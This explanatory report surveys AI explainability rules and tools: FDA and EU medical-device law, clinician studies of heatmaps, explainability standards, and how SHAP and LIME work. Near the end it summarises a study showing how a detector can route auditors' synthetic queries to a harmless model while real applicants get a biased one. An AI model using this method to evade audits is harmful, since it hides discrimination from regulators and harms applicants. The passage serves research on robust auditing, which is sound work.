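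| Tool that the FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that alters the result | Criterion it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose infections | 1 |
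| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | It analyses the image itself | 1 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | It predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | 4 |

The tools in the first column give one specific answer, which strictly speaking fails criterion 3. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such tools if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria. This loosens its policy, since an earlier FDA overview listed risk scores among the outputs that made software a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not explained when a decision is "time critical". The developer of a tool that predicts complications within a week would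 have to guess whether the term applies.

### What makers of regulated devices supply

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published non-binding joint transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The regulators define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. By adding "when available", they accept that some manufacturers will have no logic to communicate.

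The FDA went into more detail in January 2025 with draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It would have manufacturers describe a model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the data behind it, and its performance in different patient groups. The draft includes an example of a *model card*, a short standard summary of such facts. The FDA has not finalised the draft, and its guidance agenda puts the final version on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

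Performance figures can be more useful to a clinician than an explanation, provided she also knows which patients they came from. The figures can help her estimate how often a positive result is correct, which a heatmap can't show. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its X-ray tool detects 92% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 88% of people without pneumonia. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the tool flags 92 of them and 108 people who don't have it, so 46% of its flags are correct. In a screening programme where only 20 of every 1,000 people have pneumonia, it flags about 18 of them and 118 others, so about one flag in seven is correct.

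Many manufacturers publish less than that. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points, such as whether they described the training data. The average score was 3.3, and about half of the summaries reported no performance figure. The FDA may have received much more information, but a hospital choosing between products may have only the summary and the manufacturer's material.

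Some imaging products mark the suspicious part of a scan, but whether a product may do so depends on its intended use. The FDA has one category for software that points radiologists to possible abnormalities and another for triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue. By definition, triage software does not highlight a specific location in the original image. A manufacturer that added a heatmap to the scan to explain the software's alert would be selling a different kind of device, and would need evidence that the marks are safe for radiologists to use.

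### Disclosure about tools in health records

Many predictive tools run inside the electronic records that clinicians use every day. A rule from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, requires developers who supply these tools as part of certified record software to let users see 31 facts about each tool, called source attributes (ONC, 2024). These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, how the developer tested its validity and fairness, and uses to avoid. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

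These facts describe the tool as a whole, so a nurse could look up how well a sepsis model performed in testing but not why it flagged a particular patient.

The office, now called ASTP/ONC, wants to "fully remove" these requirements, which it calls the AI model card requirements, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its summary of the proposed rule HTI-5. Its reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Clinical utility is a fair test for any disclosure rule, but developers had only had to comply since January 2025, about a year before the proposal, which left little time to demonstrate it. In August 2026 the office still listed HTI-5 as a proposal, so the 2024 requirements appear to remain in force.

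### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer must have clinical evidence, manage risks and supply instructions that state the device's purpose, performance and limits. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent *notified body* checks this before the device goes on sale. The MDR does not require the manufacturer to explain individual outputs.

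An AI device that needs assessment by a notified body is also high-risk under the AI Act. Its manufacturer will therefore have to provide a system that clinicians can oversee and whose output hospitals can interpret. These duties are now due to apply in August 2028. The manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file. For the X-ray tool, the AI Act would require it to add information on how to read the tool's score and how clinicians can recognise and override its mistakes.

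This arrangement may not last. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations. The Council wanted both sets of duties to apply in parallel and prevailed in the final negotiations, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. MedTech Europe, an industry group, then turned to a separate reform of device law that the European Commission had proposed in December 2025.

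Under that reform, the MDR would take precedence and the AI Act's requirements for devices would in effect move into one of its annexes, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing organisations and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final law. The effect on explanations depends largely on whether the duties on interpretable output and human oversight carry over unchanged.

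Patients rarely have a right to an explanation under the AI Act or the GDPR when a doctor makes the decision with the help of a medical device. France goes further than most countries. Its 2021 bioethics law requires health professionals to tell patients when they use a device trained on large datasets, and requires designers to make its operation explainable to users.

### Whether explanations help clinicians

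Criterion 4 and the AI Act's oversight rules are both based on the assumption that clinicians with enough information will notice when a machine is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of that assumption in a 2023 randomised study by asking 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

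| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps undid only about two points of the damage, and the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit, but it makes heatmaps hard to rely on as a safeguard. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, and training might have helped them more than the heatmaps did.

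Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with AI advice. One marked the relevant area of the image, and the other compared the case with typical examples of the diagnosis. When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the comparison. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with the marked area and 26.1% with the comparison, so the more persuasive explanation did not protect physicians from the AI's errors.

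More recent results are somewhat better for explanations that use clinicians' own concepts. In a 2025 study, Tirtha Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An AI system that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 percentage points over a system without explanations. The dermatologists' eyes fixed on the image more often when they disagreed with the AI, which the team took as a sign of greater mental effort. The gain in accuracy was small but statistically significant, and 16 images are a narrow basis for conclusions about clinical practice.

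Clinicians' acceptance of advice is easier to raise than their accuracy, and it is a poor substitute for it. Hur and colleagues (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to order before operations, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI recommendation. They measured how far each answer moved toward the advice as a fraction of the original gap, so a doctor who went from two units to three after a recommendation of four would score 0.5. The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with both the chart and a clinical explanation. Moving toward bad advice raises the score as much as moving toward good advice, so a manufacturer could present these results as evidence that explanations build trust without showing that they improve decisions.

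All four studies used prepared cases, so none shows what happens to patients. They also tested explanations of single outputs, whereas criterion 4 calls for broader information, including data sources and known limits. Researchers have done little to test whether this broader information helps clinicians catch errors.

### The dispute over mandatory explainability

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods offered a "false hope" of explaining individual diagnoses. A doctor who sees a heatmap will tend to assume that the model found what she would have looked for in the marked area, so the map can make her more confident in a wrong answer. The researchers instead recommended testing models thoroughly in the hospitals and patient groups where they will be used. Doctors already rely on this kind of evidence for some treatments. They prescribed paracetamol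 for decades because they had evidence that it worked, even though they didn't fully understand how.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness, because a model's accuracy can change when the model moves to another hospital, whereas a tablet stays the same. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and often performed worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Heatmaps helped the team see that the networks were responding partly to the metal markers that technicians place on the X-ray plate. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept explanation methods as a tool for developers auditing a model in this way, but they argue against relying on them at the bedside.

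In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen make a legal argument against requiring explanations. They object that post-hoc methods, which they call "insincere-by-design", often cannot guide action, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements such as blame. Suppose a tool attributes a patient's high cardiac risk mainly to her blood pressure. Her doctor still doesn't know whether lowering it would reduce the risk. If the prediction is wrong and harms her, a court could not safely assign blame based on an explanation that might not match what the model did. Babic and Cohen prefer inherently interpretable models where they are suitable, and want lawmakers to confront the possible loss of accuracy openly.

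Their second objection is strongest against tools that build a simpler imitation of the model. It is weaker when the manufacturer reruns the real model with one input changed, because the result shows how that model itself behaves. The objection also leaves the doctor's problem unsolved when the most accurate model is not interpretable and the hospital has good reason to use it.

Defenders of explanation reply that people need some grounds for doubting an output before they can contest it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that to do so they need information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the health professionals divided the work. Patients and doctors could use some of this information without a heatmap or access to the model's activations. A patient whose record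 wrongly lists her as a non-smoker could challenge a low risk score once she saw the inputs. Her doctor could discount the score after learning that the developer had tested the tool on few women her age.

Ghassemi and her co-authors could accept most of that list, since careful testing produces much of it. The remaining disagreement concerns errors that neither the inputs nor the test results reveal, such as a network relying on a metal marker instead of the lung. A patient or doctor is unlikely to discover such an error from one case. The manufacturer or a regulator could look for it across thousands of cases, and might have more use for tools that examine the network itself.

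## How technical standards define explainability

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" but leaves technical standards to define how to measure that. A provider checking whether its hiring tool is explainable enough will therefore probably consult a standard before consulting a lawyer.

### How a standard acquires legal force

Under the AI Act, only a *harmonised* European standard has special legal effect. The European Commission requests one from CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Türkiye and the UK. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The Commission reviews it, and then the national members put it out for public comment and vote on it. A draft passes only if enough countries support it and those countries represent enough people. After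 publication, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities must assume that the provider's system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

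If a harmonised standard let the provider of Nadia's hiring tool satisfy Article 13 by telling employers what a score means and how often it is wrong, the provider would no longer have to argue that the tool is "sufficiently transparent". An authority that wanted the tool to give reasons for each score would first have to show that the standard fell short of the law. Few authorities are likely to try, so the standards committee's definition can become the one used in practice. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance in its own way.

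The presumption of conformity does not cover the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act, so no harmonised standard will determine what Nadia's employer must write to her. International standards do not create this presumption by themselves. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard without seeking legal effect for it, as they planned to do with the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

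### Competing definitions

In *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), Nannini, Balayn and Smith found no consensus among standards specialists on what explainability or interpretability means, and newer documents have not produced one.

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which sets out basic AI vocabulary, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. Judith's lender could meet this definition by telling her that her F rating and her existing debts counted most.

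ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254, shifts the emphasis from factors to reasons, describing an explainable system as one that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". It catalogues methods that companies can use to comply with regulation, from error analysis and post-hoc explanations to inherently interpretable models. An annex warns that explanations can feed confirmation bias or be too persuasive.

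A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft of the specification also defines *behavioural accuracy*, which is how closely a system's actual decisions match those an explanation would lead someone to expect. For example, the rule "refuse anyone rated below C" might correctly predict 94% of a lender's decisions. The definition sets no minimum score. Even a high score would not prove that the model uses the rule, because the model might instead rely on late payments, which tend to go with low ratings.

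ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), a transparency standard, gives companies a common set of headings for describing an AI system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its data. The German standards institute DIN published an earlier draft, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), as a prospective European standard.

IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs. Buyers or regulators can choose the level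 they want. An assessor can check whether a product has the necessary features, but it is much harder to check whether the answer to a level 3 question is true.

The US standards institute addressed that problem in NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which is a research report and not a formal standard. Its principles are:

1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
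2. Meaningfulness: the intended audience can understand them.
3. Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

The third principle is close to a faithfulness requirement. The report distinguishes it from decision accuracy, since a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong decision.

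| Document | Measurable threshold | Named methods | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | None for explainability | None in its definition | Not in its definition |
| TS 6254 | None | A broad catalogue | Relevant to some methods, but the user chooses the method |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | None | None; it organises information | Descriptions of the model, without a duty to analyse its activations |
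| IEEE 7001 | Graded levels, but no level that every product must reach | None prescribed | Not needed for the user levels |
| NISTIR 8312 | None | Examples, including SHAP and LIME | Not required, although an explanation must be accurate |

ISO and IEC documents themselves define explainability in more than one way. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (November 2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, takes its definition from an ISO/IEC report on software testing, which defines explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". This wording is closer to interpretability because it refers to how the system reached a result, and a person could know which factors mattered without knowing how the system combined them.

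### The refused loan under two standards

TS 6254 and the US principles can lead to opposite conclusions about the same refusal letter. Suppose Judith's lender has a written policy of refusing anyone whose debts exceed 45% of income, and hers are at 50%. The lender's neural network never received that policy. When the lender reruns her application with debts at 20%, the network still refuses her, but when the lender changes only her postcode, the network approves the loan. The lender nevertheless writes to her that it refused the loan because of her debts.

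Under the ISO/IEC draft, an explanation can express either a *rationale*, which identifies what affected the system's decision, or a *justification*, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the system. The lender's letter gives a justification, because debts of 50% are enough for a refusal under the lender's policy. But the letter does not meet the US principle of explanation accuracy, because Judith's debts did not cause the refusal.

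| What the lender does | TS 6254, using the draft's definitions | NISTIR 8312 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites her debts, although the postcode decided the case | An explanation, as a justification | Fails on explanation accuracy |
| Cites her postcode, after confirming its effect by rerunning the application | An explanation, as a rationale | Satisfies explanation accuracy |
| Sends her the network's weights | Not an explanation she can understand | Fails on meaningfulness |
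| Correctly explains a refusal by a network built only for salaried borrowers, although she is starting a business | An explanation | Fails on knowledge limits |

A justification is enough in some settings, such as when a doctor checks a recommended drug against a guideline. But EU data-protection law and US lending law both entitle Judith to the reasons that actually led the lender to refuse her, so the lender's letter could count as an explanation under the draft and still break both laws.

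The US principles are the better guide for this lender, though they would not require it to examine the network's internals either. Two reruns were enough to show that the letter was inaccurate. Reruns would be less conclusive if the network relied on a subtle combination of postcode, age and employer, because the lender would have to know which combination to test.

### The European standard on transparency and oversight

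The most important European standard for explainability is EN 18229, the *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is still unfinished, but it will cover the articles that are the basis for the duty to make a high-risk system's output interpretable.

JTC 21 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together in the first part of the standard. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, recommended that draft as a technical reference in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). ETUC reported that the committee dealt with the last objections to the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the Commission. The committee then divided the work, and in March the Serbian standards institute, ISS, registered a separate project on transparency and human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By July, transparency and human oversight had become two separate parts, according to a Luxembourg government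 summary, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

| Part | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft released for comment and vote in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Still a draft in November 2026 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published in August 2026; German comment period ended on 7 October |

The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), sets out how providers should decide which events to record. Logs could help the provider of Nadia's tool establish which version scored her application and whether a recruiter overruled it, but a log of inputs, outputs and interventions doesn't show why the network produced a score of 58. The draft also relies on three other standards, on quality management, risk management and international logging practice. None of them was final at the time, and a delay to one document can delay others.

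The draft on human oversight comes closer to addressing explanation. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it has clauses on helping designated staff interpret outputs, on training material for those staff, and on testing for automation bias. The two clauses on interpretation take up about one page of a 29-page document. The draft gives more space to monitoring, alerts, and functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. That balance fits the more modest reading of Article 14, under which recruiters need not know how the network computed a score.

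The part on transparency matters most for Article 13 and is the furthest behind. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its scope as terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. This breadth makes a precise test difficult, because the same document has to work for hiring tools, exam scoring and credit models.

### How the delay affected the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC had planned to open the vote on the first part of EN 18229, which covers logging, on 12 February 2025, but they opened it on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. The original start date for most high-risk rules was then only nine weeks away. The vote on the quality-management standard had taken twelve weeks, so a logging vote of the same length would have ended after that start date.

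The quality-management standard, EN 18286, shows why the work is slow. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the standard is meant to give providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires them to have a quality-management system. The draft failed a vote in January 2026, falling short on both the number of countries in favour and the population they represented, and drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and by July Luxembourg listed it as a published standard.

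In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the law firm Cooley describes late standards as the primary reason for the new 2027 date. Providers could have complied without a harmonised standard, but they would not have had the presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by allowing some drafts to go straight to publication after a successful vote. They aimed to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The transparency part was still a draft in November. The postponement gives the committee another year, which it may need because the Commission must also assess each finished standard before citing it.

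### Who should decide what the law means

Critics object that private committees are settling legal questions. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, that standards bodies would do much of its real rule-making. Engineers have no special authority to decide how much Nadia should learn about her score, or whether a justification can replace the real reason, because these are questions about her rights.

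*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that more than half of the members of the JTC 21 committee came from companies or consultancies. A provider of hiring tools has an obvious interest in a transparency requirement that it can meet with a manual. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, about how the Commission ensures that standards are developed openly and inclusively. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, sided with the group at least in part (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

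Secrecy and fees make it harder for outsiders to criticise the standards. JTC 21's members must keep ongoing projects confidential, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for its edition of the human-oversight draft. Nadia might have to buy a document to find out what the law on her job application means. In 2024, in a case involving toy-safety standards, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

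Defenders of the system reply that lawmakers lack the expertise to decide which events a log should contain, how to test whether recruiters over-rely on a score, and what counts as an adequate accuracy report. The people with that expertise mostly work for companies that build or test AI. Nannini and colleagues partly support this argument. They found that official policies often rest on coarse ideas of what an explanation is and whether a company can provide one. They also warn that vague terms leave too much to the discretion of whoever provides the explanation, which is an argument for more detailed standards.

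Trade unions and consumer groups take part in the committee alongside companies, and Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts. The failed vote on quality management shows that the national members do not simply approve whatever the committee sends them. However, participating is easier for a large company, which can pay an employee to attend a five-day meeting in London and work through more than a thousand comments, than for a consumer group, which may have one person for all of its AI work.

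Technical expertise is a strong reason to let a standards committee set rules for logging and testing, but a weak reason to let it define an explanation. A statistician can measure how well an explanation predicts a model's decisions, but statistical expertise can't determine whether 94% agreement is good enough when the other 6% of applicants receive false reasons. The legislature could set the minimum level of agreement, or at least require that explanations give the actual reasons, and leave the measurement to the committee.

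The Commission can adopt its own rules, called *common specifications*, when suitable standards are not available. In October 2026 it proposed clarifying when it may use them, setting firmer deadlines for standards and making it easier for smaller firms to take part in standard-setting (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). Common specifications would make a public institution responsible for defining transparency, although the Commission would still need many of the same experts to write the definition.

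## How SHAP and LIME work, and why they became the default

Technical standards mostly let companies choose their own explanation methods, and many choose SHAP or LIME. Both are free software tools for feature attribution that work without access to a model's internals. A lender only has to submit applications and read the scores, so it can use either tool on a neural network it built or on a supplier's model it can only query.

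### LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, came first. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), described it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way for people to judge whether to rely on a prediction. Their idea was that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave quite simply near one case, just as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight. To explain why a lender's network gave an applicant a low score, LIME takes four steps:

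1. It perturbs the application, making several thousand copies with randomly altered income, debts and other entries.
2. It queries the network with each copy and records the score.
3. It weights the copies by how similar they are to the real application. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real application and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02.
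4. It fits a simple model to the weighted results, normally a sum of a few inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. Those coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's network and x is the applicant. L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, weighted by πₓ from step 3, so a small L means that g closely matches f near this applicant. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting how many inputs g may use, which keeps g short enough to read.

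Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME to examine a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data, so its accuracy did not reveal a problem. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

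LIME's output depends on the random copies and on the width of the neighbourhood, so two analysts can get different explanations of the same refusal. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. If the network's behaviour changes sharply even close to the applicant, no simple sum will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and his co-authors suggest measuring how well g fits and reporting the result to the user.

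### SHAP divides up a difference

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, borrows from game theory. When several players earn a sum together, the Shapley value settles how much each should receive. The players join one at a time, each is credited with what the total gains on their arrival, and the credits are averaged over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players. The sum to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a starting score, usually the average over some group of people. The share of input i is

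φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that does not include i, s is the size of that group, and v(S) is the score to expect when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is what input i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group arrives before i. The formula adds up the results for every possible S.

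Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only SHAP has all three of the following properties. The shares add up exactly to the difference being explained, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third properties.

SHAP software nearly always has to approximate. Most models can't score an application with the income left blank, so the software fills the gap with incomes from other applicants and averages the results. It usually treats the inputs as independent, so it can produce unrealistic applicants, such as someone who earns $20,000 a year and repays $9,000 a month. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with every added input, to about a million for 20 inputs and about a quadrillion for 50. *Robustness and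 Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that works for every model.

Kernel SHAP, the version for any model, gets around this by sampling groups and fitting a weighted sum, much as LIME does. It uses different weights, which Lundberg and Lee derived so that a fit to all the groups would return the Shapley values. With n inputs, a group of size s gets a weight of (n − 1) divided by the product of s, (n − s) and the number of groups of that size. With ten inputs, a single input gets a weight of 0.1 and a group of five gets about 0.0014, because groups containing very few or nearly all of the inputs reveal the most about each input's effect.

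Faster versions of SHAP use the model's structure. Tree SHAP follows the branches of models built from decision trees, and Deep SHAP passes contributions backward through a neural network's layers. Both need access to the model itself, but they still produce only a number for each input.

### One refusal, two main reasons

Suppose a model uses only income and debt and gives an applicant a 0.20 probability of approval. The average probability over all applicants is 0.50. The expected probability is 0.40 given only her income and 0.45 given only her debt.

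Income lowers the probability by 0.10 if it is added first (from 0.50 to 0.40) and by 0.25 if it is added after debt (from 0.45 to 0.20), so its share is the average, −0.175. Debt lowers it by 0.05 if added first and by 0.20 if added second, so its share is −0.125. Together they account for the whole drop of 0.30, and income is the main reason for the refusal.

Now the lender compares her with approved applicants instead:

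| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Only income known | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Only debt known | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both known | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income's share | −0.175 | −0.225 |
| Debt's share | −0.125 | −0.375 |

The model and the applicant have not changed, but debt is now the main reason. Both calculations are correct. One explains why she scored lower than the average applicant, and the other why she scored lower than people who got loans, which is probably closer to what she wants to know.

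The main reason on Judith's US scorecard also changed with the comparison group, because for a scorecard that simply adds up points, an input's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that input minus the comparison group's average. The official commentary on US lending law accepts either comparison for scorecards, so a US lender could probably defend either for a neural network. But if a lender uses whatever comparison data is at hand, that choice can determine the main reason in its refusal letters without the lender realizing it.

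### Why companies adopted them

A bank can add SHAP or LIME to an existing model without rebuilding it, and can keep the same tool when it replaces the model. The software is free and runs quickly on ordinary financial data. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain an output from a random forest of 1,000 trees, compared with about ten minutes for an image. Both tools produce a ranked list of inputs, each marked as raising or lowering the score. Such a list converts almost directly into the reason codes a bank needs for its paperwork, unlike a trace of a network's activations.

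Legal pressure helped too. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) lists GDPR compliance among the reasons companies turned to explanation tools. It also mentions LIME's user-friendly pictures as an advance on statistics meant for developers.

The best figures on actual use come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the UK's conduct regulator. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values. Only feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was more common, at 72%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and so works with Tree SHAP, made up 32% of all reported uses of AI. The figures for explanation methods count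 firms, so a bank that tried SHAP once on a fraud model counts as much as one that uses it for every refusal.

Evidence from the rest of Europe is thinner. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. Most of the banks used explanation tools, but they defined explainability differently. They mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring. The supervisors warn against generalising from so few banks. Deloitte's *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models* summarises a European Banking Authority consultation on the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Shapley values were the most common tool, at 40% of 14 respondents. Since 40% of 14 is not a whole number, the figure may be a share of answers rather than respondents.

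SHAP and LIME are standard only where a bank uses a model that is hard to interpret without them. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that logistic regression and similar simple formulas are still the main way to estimate default risk, largely because people can interpret them directly.

### Hiding a biased model

A company can also fool both methods by detecting the artificial applicants they create. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with these tools. They built a system in which a detector sends applications that look real to a biased model and suspected altered copies to a harmless one. The regulator's tool therefore mostly explains the harmless model, while real people receive the biased decisions.

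The team tested this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models used nothing but race in the first two cases and nothing but gender in the third. The harmless models used an irrelevant decoy input or, for the loans, the size of repayments relative to income. The attack succeeded when the decoy replaced race or gender as the most important input in the explanation:

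| | Defendants | Communities | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME fooled | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP fooled | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP fooled, with two decoys | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Agreement with the biased model on real cases, in the SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero and the decoy's went from zero to 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool because its shares must add up to the whole difference, which tends to spread some of the attribution to other inputs. Fooling SHAP also had a drawback for the company, because the detector misclassified some real people as copies. As a result, the disguised model's output differed from the biased model's for up to a quarter of real people. Against LIME, the disguised models matched the biased ones every time.

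An honest lender has no reason to build such a model, and the experiment gives little evidence of how often SHAP misleads by accident. But it does show that a regulator should not accept a clean SHAP chart as proof that a model is fair. A simpler check, comparing approval rates by race or gender, would have caught all three models because they discriminated openly on real cases. An inspector with access to the code could also have found the detector. Researchers have since looked for technical defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

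### When explanations disagree

Honest users face a different problem, because two explanation tools often give different reasons for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

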